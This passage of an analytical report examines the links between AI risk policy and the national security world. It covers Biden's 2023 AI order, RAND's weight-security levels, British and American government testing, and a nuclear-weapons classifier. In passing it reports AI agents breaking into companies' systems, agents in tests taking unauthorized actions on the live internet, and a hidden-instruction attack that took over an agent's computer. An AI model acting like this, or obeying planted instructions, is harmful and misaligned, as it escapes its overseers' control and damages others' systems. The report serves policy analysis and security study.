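The two Biden documents are the best evidence for the reply, because the same president issued both and the same successor inherited them. The broad one lasted less than a day under Trump, and the narrow one about 16 months. But the chip controls had as strong a security rationale as anything in the table, and Trump's officials weakened them anyway. The British institute survived a change from Conservative to Labour government seven months before it was renamed a security institute, so the new name can't explain its survival then. The Labour government that renamed it ended in 2026, too recently for the institute's survival since then to be much evidence either.

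The research dialogues lasted because private funding kept new governments from canceling them. According to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), private foundations pay for the one between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, which has held twelve rounds since 2019. But its findings rarely reach policymakers.

A policy's fate may depend more on who opposes it than on whether it is labeled a security measure. Nvidia stood to gain billions of dollars in sales from looser chip controls, and work on bias had political opponents in Washington. Voluntary tests for dangerous hacking skills cost companies little and offend almost no one. If opposition explains the difference, calling loss of control a security problem will protect work on it only until that work becomes expensive for a powerful company.

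Someone whose greatest fear is losing control of AI might still think Britain made a good trade-off, since the institute kept the work that matters most to them. But people whom a biased system might turn down for a job or a loan lost something.

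## Access to government and its political cost

Defenders of recruiting national security veterans count influence on policy among its main gains, and their best evidence is President Biden's executive order on AI of October 30, 2023. RAND staff helped draft the order, and Ben Buchanan, formerly of CSET, was then the White House's special adviser on AI. President Trump revoked the order less than 15 months later. By then, critics on the left and the right were already citing RAND's role as proof that wealthy donors had captured AI policy.

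### What the 2023 order required

Section 4 of the order (Federal Register, 2023) told the Commerce Department to make developers of the most powerful models report to the government on their training plans, who held the finished model's weights, how they protected the training process and the weights, and how the model did in red-team tests. Until the government wrote its own testing guidance, companies had to include any tests they had run of whether a model could help make biological weapons, exploit software flaws, influence events or copy itself. Self-copying is one of the AI risk field's long-standing worries about loss of control.

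The reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' location and computing power. The threshold for clusters was a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations a second in one data center with very fast internal connections. At that maximum speed, a cluster would need about 12 days to train a model at the 10²⁶ threshold. At 40 percent of that speed, it would need about a month.

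Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry for national defense, to require safety reporting from American AI companies. Although the rule relied on a security law, it had nothing to do with getting ahead of China.

### Checking the claim about six recommendations

Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, had managed research programs at IARPA and then worked on technology at the National Security Council and the White House science office. On September 19, 2023, he testified to a Senate subcommittee with Dewey Murdick of CSET and Gregory Allen (U.S. Senate, 2023). In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott (2023) made six recommendations. A year later Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Jason Matheny that the order "captures all six" (Senate Commerce Committee,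 2024).

| What Alstott recommended | What section 4 of the order did |
|---|---|
| Make owners of large clusters report them, secure them and know who is running very large computations | Required reports on clusters, and told Commerce to propose rules for identifying foreign cloud customers |
| Make developers of models above 10²⁶ operations guard against theft | Required them to describe their protections, without setting a minimum |
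| Have independent assessors check these models before training, during it and before release, and hold back unsafe ones | Required companies to report their own test results, with no power to hold a model back |
| Create a safe harbor where companies and agencies can share safety problems | No such provision |
| Make sellers of gene synthesis services and machines check their customers | Set up a screening framework, which federally funded researchers' suppliers would have to follow |
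| Require screening of synthetic genetic material above a set length, such as 50 base pairs | Used the same framework, with no set length |

Cruz's claim is exaggerated. Section 4 covers five of the six subjects, and on each of them Biden did less than Alstott had asked. Even the cluster threshold was looser. Alstott suggested about 10,000 advanced chips, but reaching Biden's threshold of 10²⁰ operations a second would take about 100,000 Nvidia H100s, each of which performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision common in training.

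The closest match between Alstott's testimony and Biden's executive order is the figure of 10²⁶ operations, which Alstott called several times more than any earlier system had used. But he testified only six weeks before Biden signed the order, when RAND staff may already have been working on the draft. The White House could have got the figure from RAND, or RAND from the White House.

The largest gap is in the power to stop a dangerous model. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reported that in April 2023 Alstott emailed a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI to members of a network of policy groups, and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers of both parties. He asked the recipients to keep the document off the public internet. RAND said this was because it wasn't final. Section 4 contains no licensing requirement,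 so RAND's people got the government information about dangerous models but not the authority to block one.

### How RAND described its part

Nobody disputes that RAND helped with Biden's executive order. According to Cruz's letter, Matheny openly acknowledged it, and a RAND spokesperson later described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. Politico reported that Alstott and others had supplied "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4. In DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023), the spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, presents this as RAND's normal work of doing research and sharing it. An AI researcher interviewed by Politico and later quoted by Liberty Nation thought that, by proposing key provisions, RAND had stopped being a source of technical help and become an "influence operation".

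"Initial recommendations" and "substantial drafts" could describe the same documents, so the two accounts don't really conflict. It is harder to establish what the White House would have done without RAND. In July 2023 the White House had already persuaded leading AI companies to promise to test models before release and protect unreleased weights, so it probably would have wanted some kind of reporting anyway. RAND more plausibly affected the technical details, such as thresholds, clusters and gene synthesis. Still, with Buchanan advising on AI, the White House had drawn its own priorities partly from the same small group of institutes.

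Alstott's testimony is a poor example of what the securitization charge describes, a security veteran teaching the AI risk field to race. Alstott, a former intelligence program manager, was at the height of his access when he asked Congress to restrict American companies. He never mentioned China by name, and he wanted the United States to "communicate responsibly with our competitors" about safety. He did care about the competition, and promised that oversight would make American companies more competitive.

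### Borrowed officials and funded fellows

Some people in AI governance entered government under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities and nonprofits. These staff usually stay on their home institution's payroll, and the agency can reimburse the institution.

Matheny used the act to bring Buchanan into the White House while serving there himself between March 2021 and June 2022. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), which draws on records released under the Freedom of Information Act, reports that Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits and that the government reimbursed it at the end of each month. It also reports that Open Philanthropy supplied nearly all of CSET's funds, that Open Philanthropy's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested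 in Anthropic in 2021, and that Anthropic later supported the chip controls Buchanan helped to design.

Buchanan replied that he had taken leave from his professorship, "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He added that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

The reimbursement weakens the charge considerably. If it covered the full cost, taxpayers rather than Open Philanthropy paid for Buchanan's work in the White House. He did have a job waiting at an institute that depended on one donor, which might make a person reluctant to displease that donor. But he had argued for tighter chip controls at CSET before he joined the government, and the article offers no evidence that Moskovitz or Anthropic asked him for anything. The Examiner concedes that donors often support people who already agree with them.

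The objection is stronger for the Horizon fellows because the donor's money does pay for their work. Politico found that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows through Horizon. Three senators led the work on AI legislation under then-Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, compared the arrangement to a pro-Israel lobby paying for foreign policy experts in congressional offices.

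Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that the program had no policy goals and did not screen applicants for their views on long-term risk. According to a planning document from August 2022, however, the fellowship would consider people who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in global catastrophic risks, although it also valued "ideological diversity". Both supporters and critics told Politico that the network had grown because Congress had so few staff who understood technology.

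In 2024, Cruz wrote to several agencies, warning that AI fellows might be shaping policy "to benefit their organizations' funders and not the American people". His complaint was more about donors than veterans, since many of these fellows are young researchers who have not had defense careers.

### Attacks from the left and the right

Critics on the left thought the network was worried about the wrong things. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that talk of extinction would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and threats to privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the Biden White House's earlier blueprint for an AI bill of rights, called the focus on catastrophe "speculative science fiction". On the right, Cruz called the government's safety standards "woke" and accused RAND of taking part in a campaign to censor conservatives.

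Both sides expected large AI companies to benefit because they could afford to comply with the rules and smaller rivals could not. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, answered that rules for frontier models would burden the large companies and not start-ups. He was largely right about the 2023 order, since a company that never approached 10²⁶ operations in training a model had no model reports to file. Cruz nevertheless wrote that the order let officials monitor "all companies developing, or even considering developing, an AI model".

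His letter contains other mistakes. He called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of the AI companies, but its money came mainly from Moskovitz and his wife. He also described Matheny as a current member of the trust that oversees Anthropic, but VentureBeat reports that Matheny left it at the end of 2023. Matheny was still a trustee when RAND was working on the order. RAND said that it had reviewed the position for conflicts and that he had no financial interest in Anthropic. That addresses the concern about money, but the position could still look like a conflict of interest.

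Some people in defense resented the story for a different reason. Mark Beall, who had led AI policy at the Pentagon, told VentureBeat that officials had been working on AI "long before self-promoted 'effective altruists' stumbled into Washington policymaking circles". By his account, the field had much less influence than its opponents or supporters believed. Beall was running a company at the time that sold AI training and testing to the government, so he had reason to stress the government's competence. But the Pentagon's AI center did predate most of the funded fellows.

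These critics attacked the field for wanting to regulate too much or for regulating the wrong things. None of them said that veterans had made it hawkish.

The attacks still did RAND some harm. According to an account relayed by CryptoRank, an employee told colleagues at a staff meeting in October 2023 that the connection with Open Philanthropy might damage RAND's reputation for objectivity. Members of Congress questioned a planned research partnership between RAND and the federal standards agency. Republicans also had reason to distrust Open Philanthropy's money, since Moskovitz had pledged $20 million in 2016 to help defeat Trump.

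Trump would almost certainly have revoked Biden's order without the backlash, though the backlash gave him another argument for doing so. In July 2024, two months before Cruz wrote his letter, the Republican platform promised to repeal the order. Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, through an order that also canceled dozens of Biden's other directives, on subjects unrelated to RAND.

### What lasted after January 2025

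The reporting duties did not last. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but never finished it. The idea returned in a very different form in December 2025, when Trump told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models. According to the text in the Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents, such a standard would override conflicting state laws, which was a large part of its appeal to companies.

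The recommendations on gene synthesis did better. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for federally funded institutions to buy synthetic genetic material only from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, which is close to what Biden's executive order had asked for. It probably helped that few companies or voters have strong feelings about DNA orders.

RAND also kept its access to Congress. In March 2025 Jim Mitre testified to the Senate Armed Services Committee on the security problems of AGI, and The Washington Times (2025) opened its story with his warning about sudden "wonder weapons". The five problems that he and Joel Predd had identified also include instability and loss of control, but weapons attract more attention. A think tank can give a balanced account of the dangers and still reinforce the idea of AI as a race if its audience remembers only one of them.

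The most visible program to survive is the federal testing center that began as the US AI Safety Institute. Trump's officials renamed it twice, most recently to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. According to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, his successor resigned a few months later, and the center stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked staff to report to it informally. Critics fear political interference with the center's findings, though others think closeness to the president could bring it more money.

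The center's survival is only a modest gain. It kept some expertise inside the government, but by late 2026 the public was learning little from the center.

### The measures of 2026

The Trump administration resumed work on overseeing advanced models in the spring of 2026. Tom's Hardware treats the June executive order as a response to the software flaws that Anthropic's Mythos had found. In May, officials were considering requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a model. According to the advocacy group Encode, Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, compared the process to approving a new drug. Defense One (2026) reports that companies complained, the White House dropped a draft about two weeks before the signing, and the final order was weaker.

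Only the voluntary arrangement built around the NSA's classified tests remained. Tolomia (2026) notes that Trump presented it as a national security initiative rather than regulation. This supports Leicht's suspicion that Republicans will accept oversight more readily if it is described as a security measure.

The NSA wants more access than the order guarantees. In August its deputy director said it hoped for access to "all" models but would not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). In November Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a bill to make reviews compulsory, whose terms are described in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

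| | Biden's 2023 order | Trump's June 2026 order | American AI Security Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What developers do | Report plans, protections and test results | Give early access if they choose | Give the NSA access before release |
| Models covered | Above 10²⁶ operations, with a lower threshold for biology | Those the NSA designates after classified tests | Those that Commerce defines by regulation |
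| Main dangers | Biological weapons, hacking, influence, self-replication | Hacking | Hacking; chemical, biological and radiological weapons |
| Power to delay release | None | None | Usually, until the developer follows the NSA's recommendations |

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some tasks in the 2026 order resemble those in the one Trump revoked. Ideas from 2023 may have survived in the agencies, or it may be that any government worried about powerful models will ask to see them early because it has few other ways to learn what they can do. Self-replication, the item that came most clearly from the AI risk field, is missing from both later measures.

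Concern about models acting on their own returned after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (An order signed the same day directs agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence", so the name doesn't imply AI beyond human ability.) The companies agreed to work with independent auditors and to ensure that their systems do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the text quoted in Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. That promise addresses loss of control, although Trump had repeatedly called warnings about AI a hoax.

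The Accord is voluntary. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) suggests that such promises may still influence what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates officials set when they met the signatories on December 3. Each company is to hire an external auditor by the end of December and have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027. It will also aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review its compliance.

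On October 4, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Associated Press, 2026) also names as members Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Trump did not say in his announcement what powers the group would have.

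None of the four made his name in AI risk policy. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* reports that Clayton, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, has offered finance as a model because regulators and banks there worked out together how to measure risk. Still, an intelligence chief leading AI policy looks on paper like the securitization that critics feared. Michael came to government from business, including a period at Uber, and Kupor came from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which had campaigned against AI regulation.

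### Whether the recruits had a hand in it

There is little public evidence that the people the AI risk field had placed in government brought about these measures. According to Pirate Wires, most of Biden's senior AI staff had left for universities and think tanks, and some for AI companies. The government also had its own motives, since a model that can break into banks and hospitals can also break into federal networks. The NSA would want to see such a model regardless of any funding decisions made in 2019. The timing also fits this explanation better. The administration did little to oversee advanced models in the year after it revoked Biden's order, then acted within two months of Mythos and again after AI agents attacked real companies.

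The field may still have contributed indirectly. Anthropic, many of whose founders shared the field's concerns, tested Mythos for dangerous hacking skills and publicized what it found. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to slow down shortly before the Accord. But that influence came through a company and a technologist, and required no former intelligence officers. Officials may also have drawn on earlier work by RAND or CSET without saying so. Tucker (2026) reported in August, in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, that many details of the testing process remain confidential, so outsiders can't easily check.

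The proposed American AI Security Act comes closer to Alstott's third recommendation than anything Biden signed did. A body outside the company, the NSA, would examine a model before release, and the developer would usually have to fix any problems it found. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30 more, and the company could release the model if the government missed its deadline. Gottheimer argued that private testers lack the capacity and clearances to do this work. The bill was still with the House committees in early December and will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

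## Testing, laboratory security and other skills gained

Defenders of recruiting national security veterans say the AI risk field needs the security world's help to do certain things, much as Gottheimer says private testers do. The claim is easiest to check against things people have built: defenses against the theft of AI models, government tests, and a filter for questions about nuclear weapons.

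### RAND's security levels

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the trained model for almost nothing. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of a word), and the thief could use it without monitoring or restrictions.

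The report lists 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords to bribing employees to a military takeover of the building. It sorts attackers into five categories of "operational capacity", based on their money, skills, staff and existing access. For each category, it defines a security level (SL) that should stop those attackers.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
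| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack targets at random | Multifactor login, commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Fewer people with access to the weights, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
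| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for storing weights, eight independent layers |

If an attacker has an even chance of getting through each of several independent layers of security, the chance of getting through all of them is 25 percent with two layers, about 6 percent with four and 0.4 percent with eight. One administrator with access to several layers would invalidate this calculation, and the experts RAND consulted broadly agreed that insiders were a serious danger.

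Limits on outgoing data make a model's weights hard to steal because the files are so large. If a model takes up two terabytes and only 10 kilobytes a second can leave the building, copying it out would take more than six years. The same connection could carry about 1,700 words of text a second, enough for a research team but far too little for a service with millions of customers. RAND's experts argued heatedly about whether companies could live with such limits.

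The lead author, Sella Nevo, came to RAND from Google, where he ran a team that used machine learning to forecast floods, according to RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026). He had also taught information security, according to edX's *Sella Nevo*. The other authors include Dan Lahav, who runs a private security company now called Irregular, and Jeff Alstott, the former IARPA program manager who later testified to the Senate.

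The report drew on government experience mainly through interviews. The authors interviewed 32 experts, of whom six were government security staff and 14 worked for leading AI companies. They also thanked Chris Inglis and Anne Neuberger, who had both held senior posts at the NSA.

The government experts knew things that an engineer could not have looked up. Many told RAND that most of the sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public, so a company that plans only for publicly known attacks will prepare for too few. RAND included a small number of advanced methods because several experts said that states had used them. No public evidence of this existed, so outsiders have to take the experts' word for it.

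The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. They disagreed most about SL4 and SL5, which concern the attackers their secret experience should have helped with most. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The experts could therefore use their inside knowledge to show that state attackers were a problem more easily than to settle what would stop them.

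### How far companies have moved

RAND says that many leading AI laboratories now use Nevo's standard. RAND has an interest in saying so, but the claim has some independent support. Google DeepMind's safety framework, for example, recommends security roughly equivalent to RAND's SL2 for some dangerous capabilities and SL4 for others. This shows that companies have adopted RAND's terms, but adopting the security measures is harder.

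*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary from mid-2026, put the leading companies at about SL3. That fits an Anthropic security standard, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), that covers attacks by criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, employees and state programs that use untargeted techniques. The standard does not cover an attack that a foreign intelligence agency designs specifically for Anthropic.

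*Closing the AI Security Gap* lists three much more ordinary failures at Anthropic in the spring of 2026. A misconfigured publishing system revealed information about the Mythos Preview model too early, the company accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool, and an unauthorized group reportedly reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access. Civilian engineers know how to prevent all three, and a former intelligence officer would add little. The same commentary credits Anthropic with one measure from SL4, letting only approved programs run, and with progress toward another, limits on outgoing data.

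OpenAI tightened its security in August 2026, when it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached a critical level of hacking ability. SiliconANGLE reported that the company planned to restrict the model's network access in tests, pause development work outside such restricted settings, and pay particular attention to encrypting the weights. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the critical rating in September and accepted that such a model needs stronger safeguards during development, before its release to customers.

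The top level is much harder to reach. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, according to its *Previous goals* (2026). By October it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow its staff down, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026). But it had not focused on the physical security that should go with them.

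Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published a first draft of what the top level requires. Their attacker has the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people, up to $1 billion, and expertise years ahead of anything public. Much of the proposed defense comes from government practice:

- Buildings follow the construction rules for rooms in which intelligence staff handle secrets.
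- Links between sites pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, as the NSA advises.
- Employees go through five tiers of vetting modeled on government clearances, and nobody works alone in the most sensitive areas.

The draft credits Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, alongside current or former security chiefs from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Civilians can read many of the government rules, but someone who has worked under them can say which ones matter and which only cause delay.

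Hiring such people may still not be enough, because a retired official doesn't bring access to the government's records on foreign agents. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough to keep out foreign agents, or whether it would need classified contracts or new legal powers. In 2024 RAND had called SL5 "currently not possible" and expected that reaching it would require help from the national security community.

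The task force behind the SL5 draft hopes to make that level of security available by 2028 or 2029, mainly for a laboratory close to automating its own research. Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly do the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. If both dates are right, the protection will arrive at least a year late.

### What the security costs

These defenses involve some of the practices that critics of securitization object to. A laboratory at SL5 would divide its staff into tiers, monitor the most trusted closely and restrict what they can do after they leave. Outside safety researchers would probably find it harder to study its models, and foreign employees might be unable to answer vetters' questions satisfactorily.

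Keeping ideas secret would have even greater drawbacks. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the five security levels to algorithmic secrets. Limits on outgoing data can't stop employees from talking about these secrets, so companies would have to rely on restricting who knows them, which conflicts directly with open research.

Technical advice can also come with strategic goals. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) asked more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society to rank what AI security needs. They ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI as most important, and a free library of security tools and guidance as most cost-effective. The paper discloses that three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells services that some of the recommendations would create demand for, so commercial interest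 may explain parts of the agenda as well as security careers do.

But the same defenses could also help contain an AI system that tried to copy itself out of the laboratory. Thiergart and colleagues say that protections against misaligned models overlap substantially with protections against states, although their first draft includes no measures aimed specifically at such models. Someone unconcerned about the rivalry with China would still want many of these defenses.

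For SL1 to SL3, then, civilian security engineers could have done the work without veterans. Above that, companies need people who understand how states attack. Some civilians do, because states have attacked their employers. In Operation Aurora, disclosed in 2010, hackers stole trade secrets from Google and other companies, and Google's engineers had to learn from it. But few companies have had that experience, and one that waits to learn from an attack of its own may lose valuable secrets first. A small number of former officials therefore look well worth having as advisers, and they can advise on laboratory security without being put in charge of policy toward China.

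### Britain's tests of hacking ability

Britain's AI Security Institute tests models' hacking ability by giving them puzzles and simulated networks to attack. In April 2026 it published results for Mythos Preview, which succeeded on expert-level puzzles 73 percent of the time. No model could solve puzzles at that level before April 2025.

The institute also had the model try to take over a simulated corporate network. The attack had 32 steps, and the institute estimated that a person would need about 20 hours to complete it. Mythos finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished. With only ten attempts, Mythos's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. The network also had no active defenders, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, so the result doesn't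 show that Mythos could break into a well-defended company.

Even so, the institute stated the number of attempts and described the main limits of its test, while the anonymous American officials who praised Mythos that summer did neither. The institute has also tracked how quickly the length of the hacking tasks models can do is growing. It earlier estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that by mid-2026 the British estimate was at least every four months.

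When Mythos took these tests, the institute was run by Adam Beaumont, former chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* predicted that his appointment would strengthen the institute's ties to the intelligence agencies and cement its focus on national security. Hersey (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, saw it as a step toward security and defense and away from safety.

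Most of the people who supplied the testing skills came from outside national security. UK AISI says its technical staff, more than 100 people, have experience from leading industry, academic and nonprofit laboratories. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, had led a governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The institute mentions the national security community as a source of staff for its policy, operations and strategy teams, but those staff also have mixed backgrounds. One civil servant, who led the institute's research and evaluation teams, had earlier worked on COVID-19 and on housing Ukrainian refugees, according to his official biography, *Nate Burnikell*.

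The institute had been testing models for almost two years before Beaumont arrived in the autumn of 2025, so it did not need him to build its tests. He may have helped in ways outsiders can't see, for instance by getting GCHQ's hackers to judge which simulated attacks were realistic. But the institute can ask GCHQ's specialists at the National Cyber Security Centre for help no matter who its director is.

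In August 2026 Beaumont returned to GCHQ. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reports that his successor, Henry de Zoete, had advised the government on AI, helped to set up the institute and founded a technology company. The choice of a technology founder to lead the institute within a year suggests that GCHQ had not taken it over permanently.

The institute also had a containment failure in July 2026, when AI agents in its own tests took unauthorized actions on the live internet. The companies had similar failures in the same months under different leaders, so Beaumont's background probably neither caused the problem nor offered much protection against it, though one might expect an organization led by an intelligence officer to be good at containment. The underlying difficulty may be that testers can only find out what an agent will do by giving it realistic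 freedom, and nobody from any profession has long experience of containing software that looks for ways to reach its goal.

### American testing

In November 2024 the US AI Safety Institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) task force. It brought together the Pentagon (including the NSA), the Department of Energy and ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. The institute, a civilian body, chaired the task force. The institute's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, was a former OpenAI researcher who had long worked on AI risk.

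This was a sensible division of labor, because the task force needed AI researchers to get a model to show its full ability and weapons scientists to judge whether its answers would work. It borrowed the weapons scientists from agencies that already employed them. The task force has published little, so outsiders cannot tell how well the arrangement worked.

The institute's findings since it was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are easier to judge. In July 2025 its testers examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that can use websites on a person's behalf. They found two previously unknown security flaws and combined them with a hidden-instruction attack like the one on the ministry's email assistant described earlier. About half of their attempts took over the computer the agent was using, which would have let an attacker impersonate the user on other sites. OpenAI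 fixed the flaws within one business day. Finding them took knowledge of both ordinary hacking and AI agents, and many people at private security companies know ordinary hacking without ever having held a security clearance.

CAISI's next large study shows how easily test results can be used to support the framing of AI as a race. In September 2025 it compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. On average, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as the American agents to follow malicious instructions. That is useful for anyone choosing a model, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the study as proof that American AI dominates. The measurement may be sound, and testers can't control what a politician says about it, but they can choose what to compare. A study of how often American agents alone obey such instructions would have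 drawn attention to a danger that American companies could fix.

### The nuclear classifier

The case for government expertise is much stronger for nuclear weapons. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the American arsenal, began working with Anthropic in April 2024. Its specialists tested a Claude model in a top-secret computing environment to learn whether it could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Anthropic's engineers could not have graded the model's answers themselves, because the law bars people without the right clearance from seeing the correct ones.

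The NNSA then gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about nuclear weapons from a harmless one about power plants, medicine or arms control. The list was not classified, so ordinary engineers could use it. They generated hundreds of artificial conversations and built a classifier, a program that flags worrying conversations.

Anthropic announced the results in August 2025. The classifier was 96 percent accurate overall in preliminary tests. In tests on artificial conversations, it caught 94.8 percent of the harmful ones and flagged none of the harmless ones.

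False alarms matter more than that perfect score suggests, because almost everyone who asks an AI system about nuclear matters is harmless. Suppose a million such conversations include 10 dangerous ones, and the true rate of false alarms is 1 percent. The classifier would catch 9 or 10 of the dangerous conversations and flag about 10,000 harmless ones. A test with a few hundred harmless examples could easily miss an error rate that low. In real use, the classifier flagged some people who were only discussing news from the Middle East, and Anthropic needed a second step that looked at related conversations together to clear them.

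Heidy Khlaaf, the safety engineer who wants the military to keep its old standards, made a more basic objection when *Wired* asked her about the project. If a model has never been trained on sensitive nuclear material, she argued, a test that finds little danger reflects the training data more than the quality of the test. A classifier built on such results might screen for the wrong things. Anthropic can answer that the list of warning signs came from the NNSA's knowledge of weapons rather than from the model's answers. But outsiders have not seen the list, so they can't tell how much of the agency's knowledge it contains.

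The nuclear filter required someone with access to nuclear secrets. Civilian engineers could have built one from textbooks and news reports, and it would probably have caught the obvious questions, but they could not have known which innocent-looking question points to a real step in making a bomb. The person with access did not have to be a veteran on the staff of an AI policy group, though. The NNSA's specialists stayed in their government jobs, and Anthropic's engineers did the programming.

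Biology is a useful comparison because far more of its dangerous knowledge is in open journals and university laboratories. RAND has also run tests in biology, and Nevo said in July 2026 that AI models could now work with remotely operated laboratories to design and make potentially worrying products with no person involved. These tests require good biologists, most of whom have never worked for an intelligence agency.

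## Former officials inside AI companies

OpenAI and Anthropic get help from specialists in government, and have also put former officials on their staffs, boards and advisory councils. The companies want them for at least four purposes: selling to defense agencies, managing political risk, securing their systems and shaping safety policy. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon that began in early 2026 is a good test of what former officials can do for a company, because Anthropic already had a very senior group of advisers.

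### What the companies hired for

OpenAI cited security when it added Paul Nakasone to its board in June 2024. Nakasone, a retired Army general, had recently stepped down as director of the NSA and head of Cyber Command, which runs the military's hacking operations. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI said he would help protect it from "increasingly sophisticated bad actors". He also joined a new safety and security committee, which replaced a safety team the company had disbanded.

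Edward Snowden, who leaked NSA documents in 2013, called Nakasone's appointment a betrayal of everyone's rights and told people not to trust OpenAI's products. The surveillance worry had some basis because Nakasone had acknowledged in a letter to Senator Ron Wyden that the NSA bought commercial data about Americans' internet traffic. But there is no public evidence that he gave the agency access to ChatGPT users' data. A better objection is that his expertise covers only half of the committee's job. He knows how states break into networks, but the team OpenAI disbanded had studied whether AI systems would do what their developers intended.

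Job advertisements describe the purposes of these hires more plainly than press releases do. OpenAI advertised for someone to lead its cyber testing work with the government, who would "own the political, policy, and institutional relationships" while technical leaders often kept control of the tests. OpenAI's *Head of Government Cyber Integration* describes a post in the division that serves government customers, and leaves measuring models' abilities to the research and safety teams. A former official in either job would deal with the government and leave judging the model to engineers.

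Anthropic announced its National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council in August 2025. ExecutiveBiz lists 11 members, including Patrick Shanahan, a former acting secretary of defense; David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA; Dave Luber, a former NSA cybersecurity director; and two former heads of the nuclear weapons agency. Another member was Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners who had recommended an AI Manhattan Project. The council's goals were mostly commercial, with some policy. Anthropic wanted it to find uses for AI in intelligence, cybersecurity and science, expand the company's partnerships with government, and support industry standards.

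The table gives the likeliest main purpose of six appointments, judging by the job and the company's explanation.

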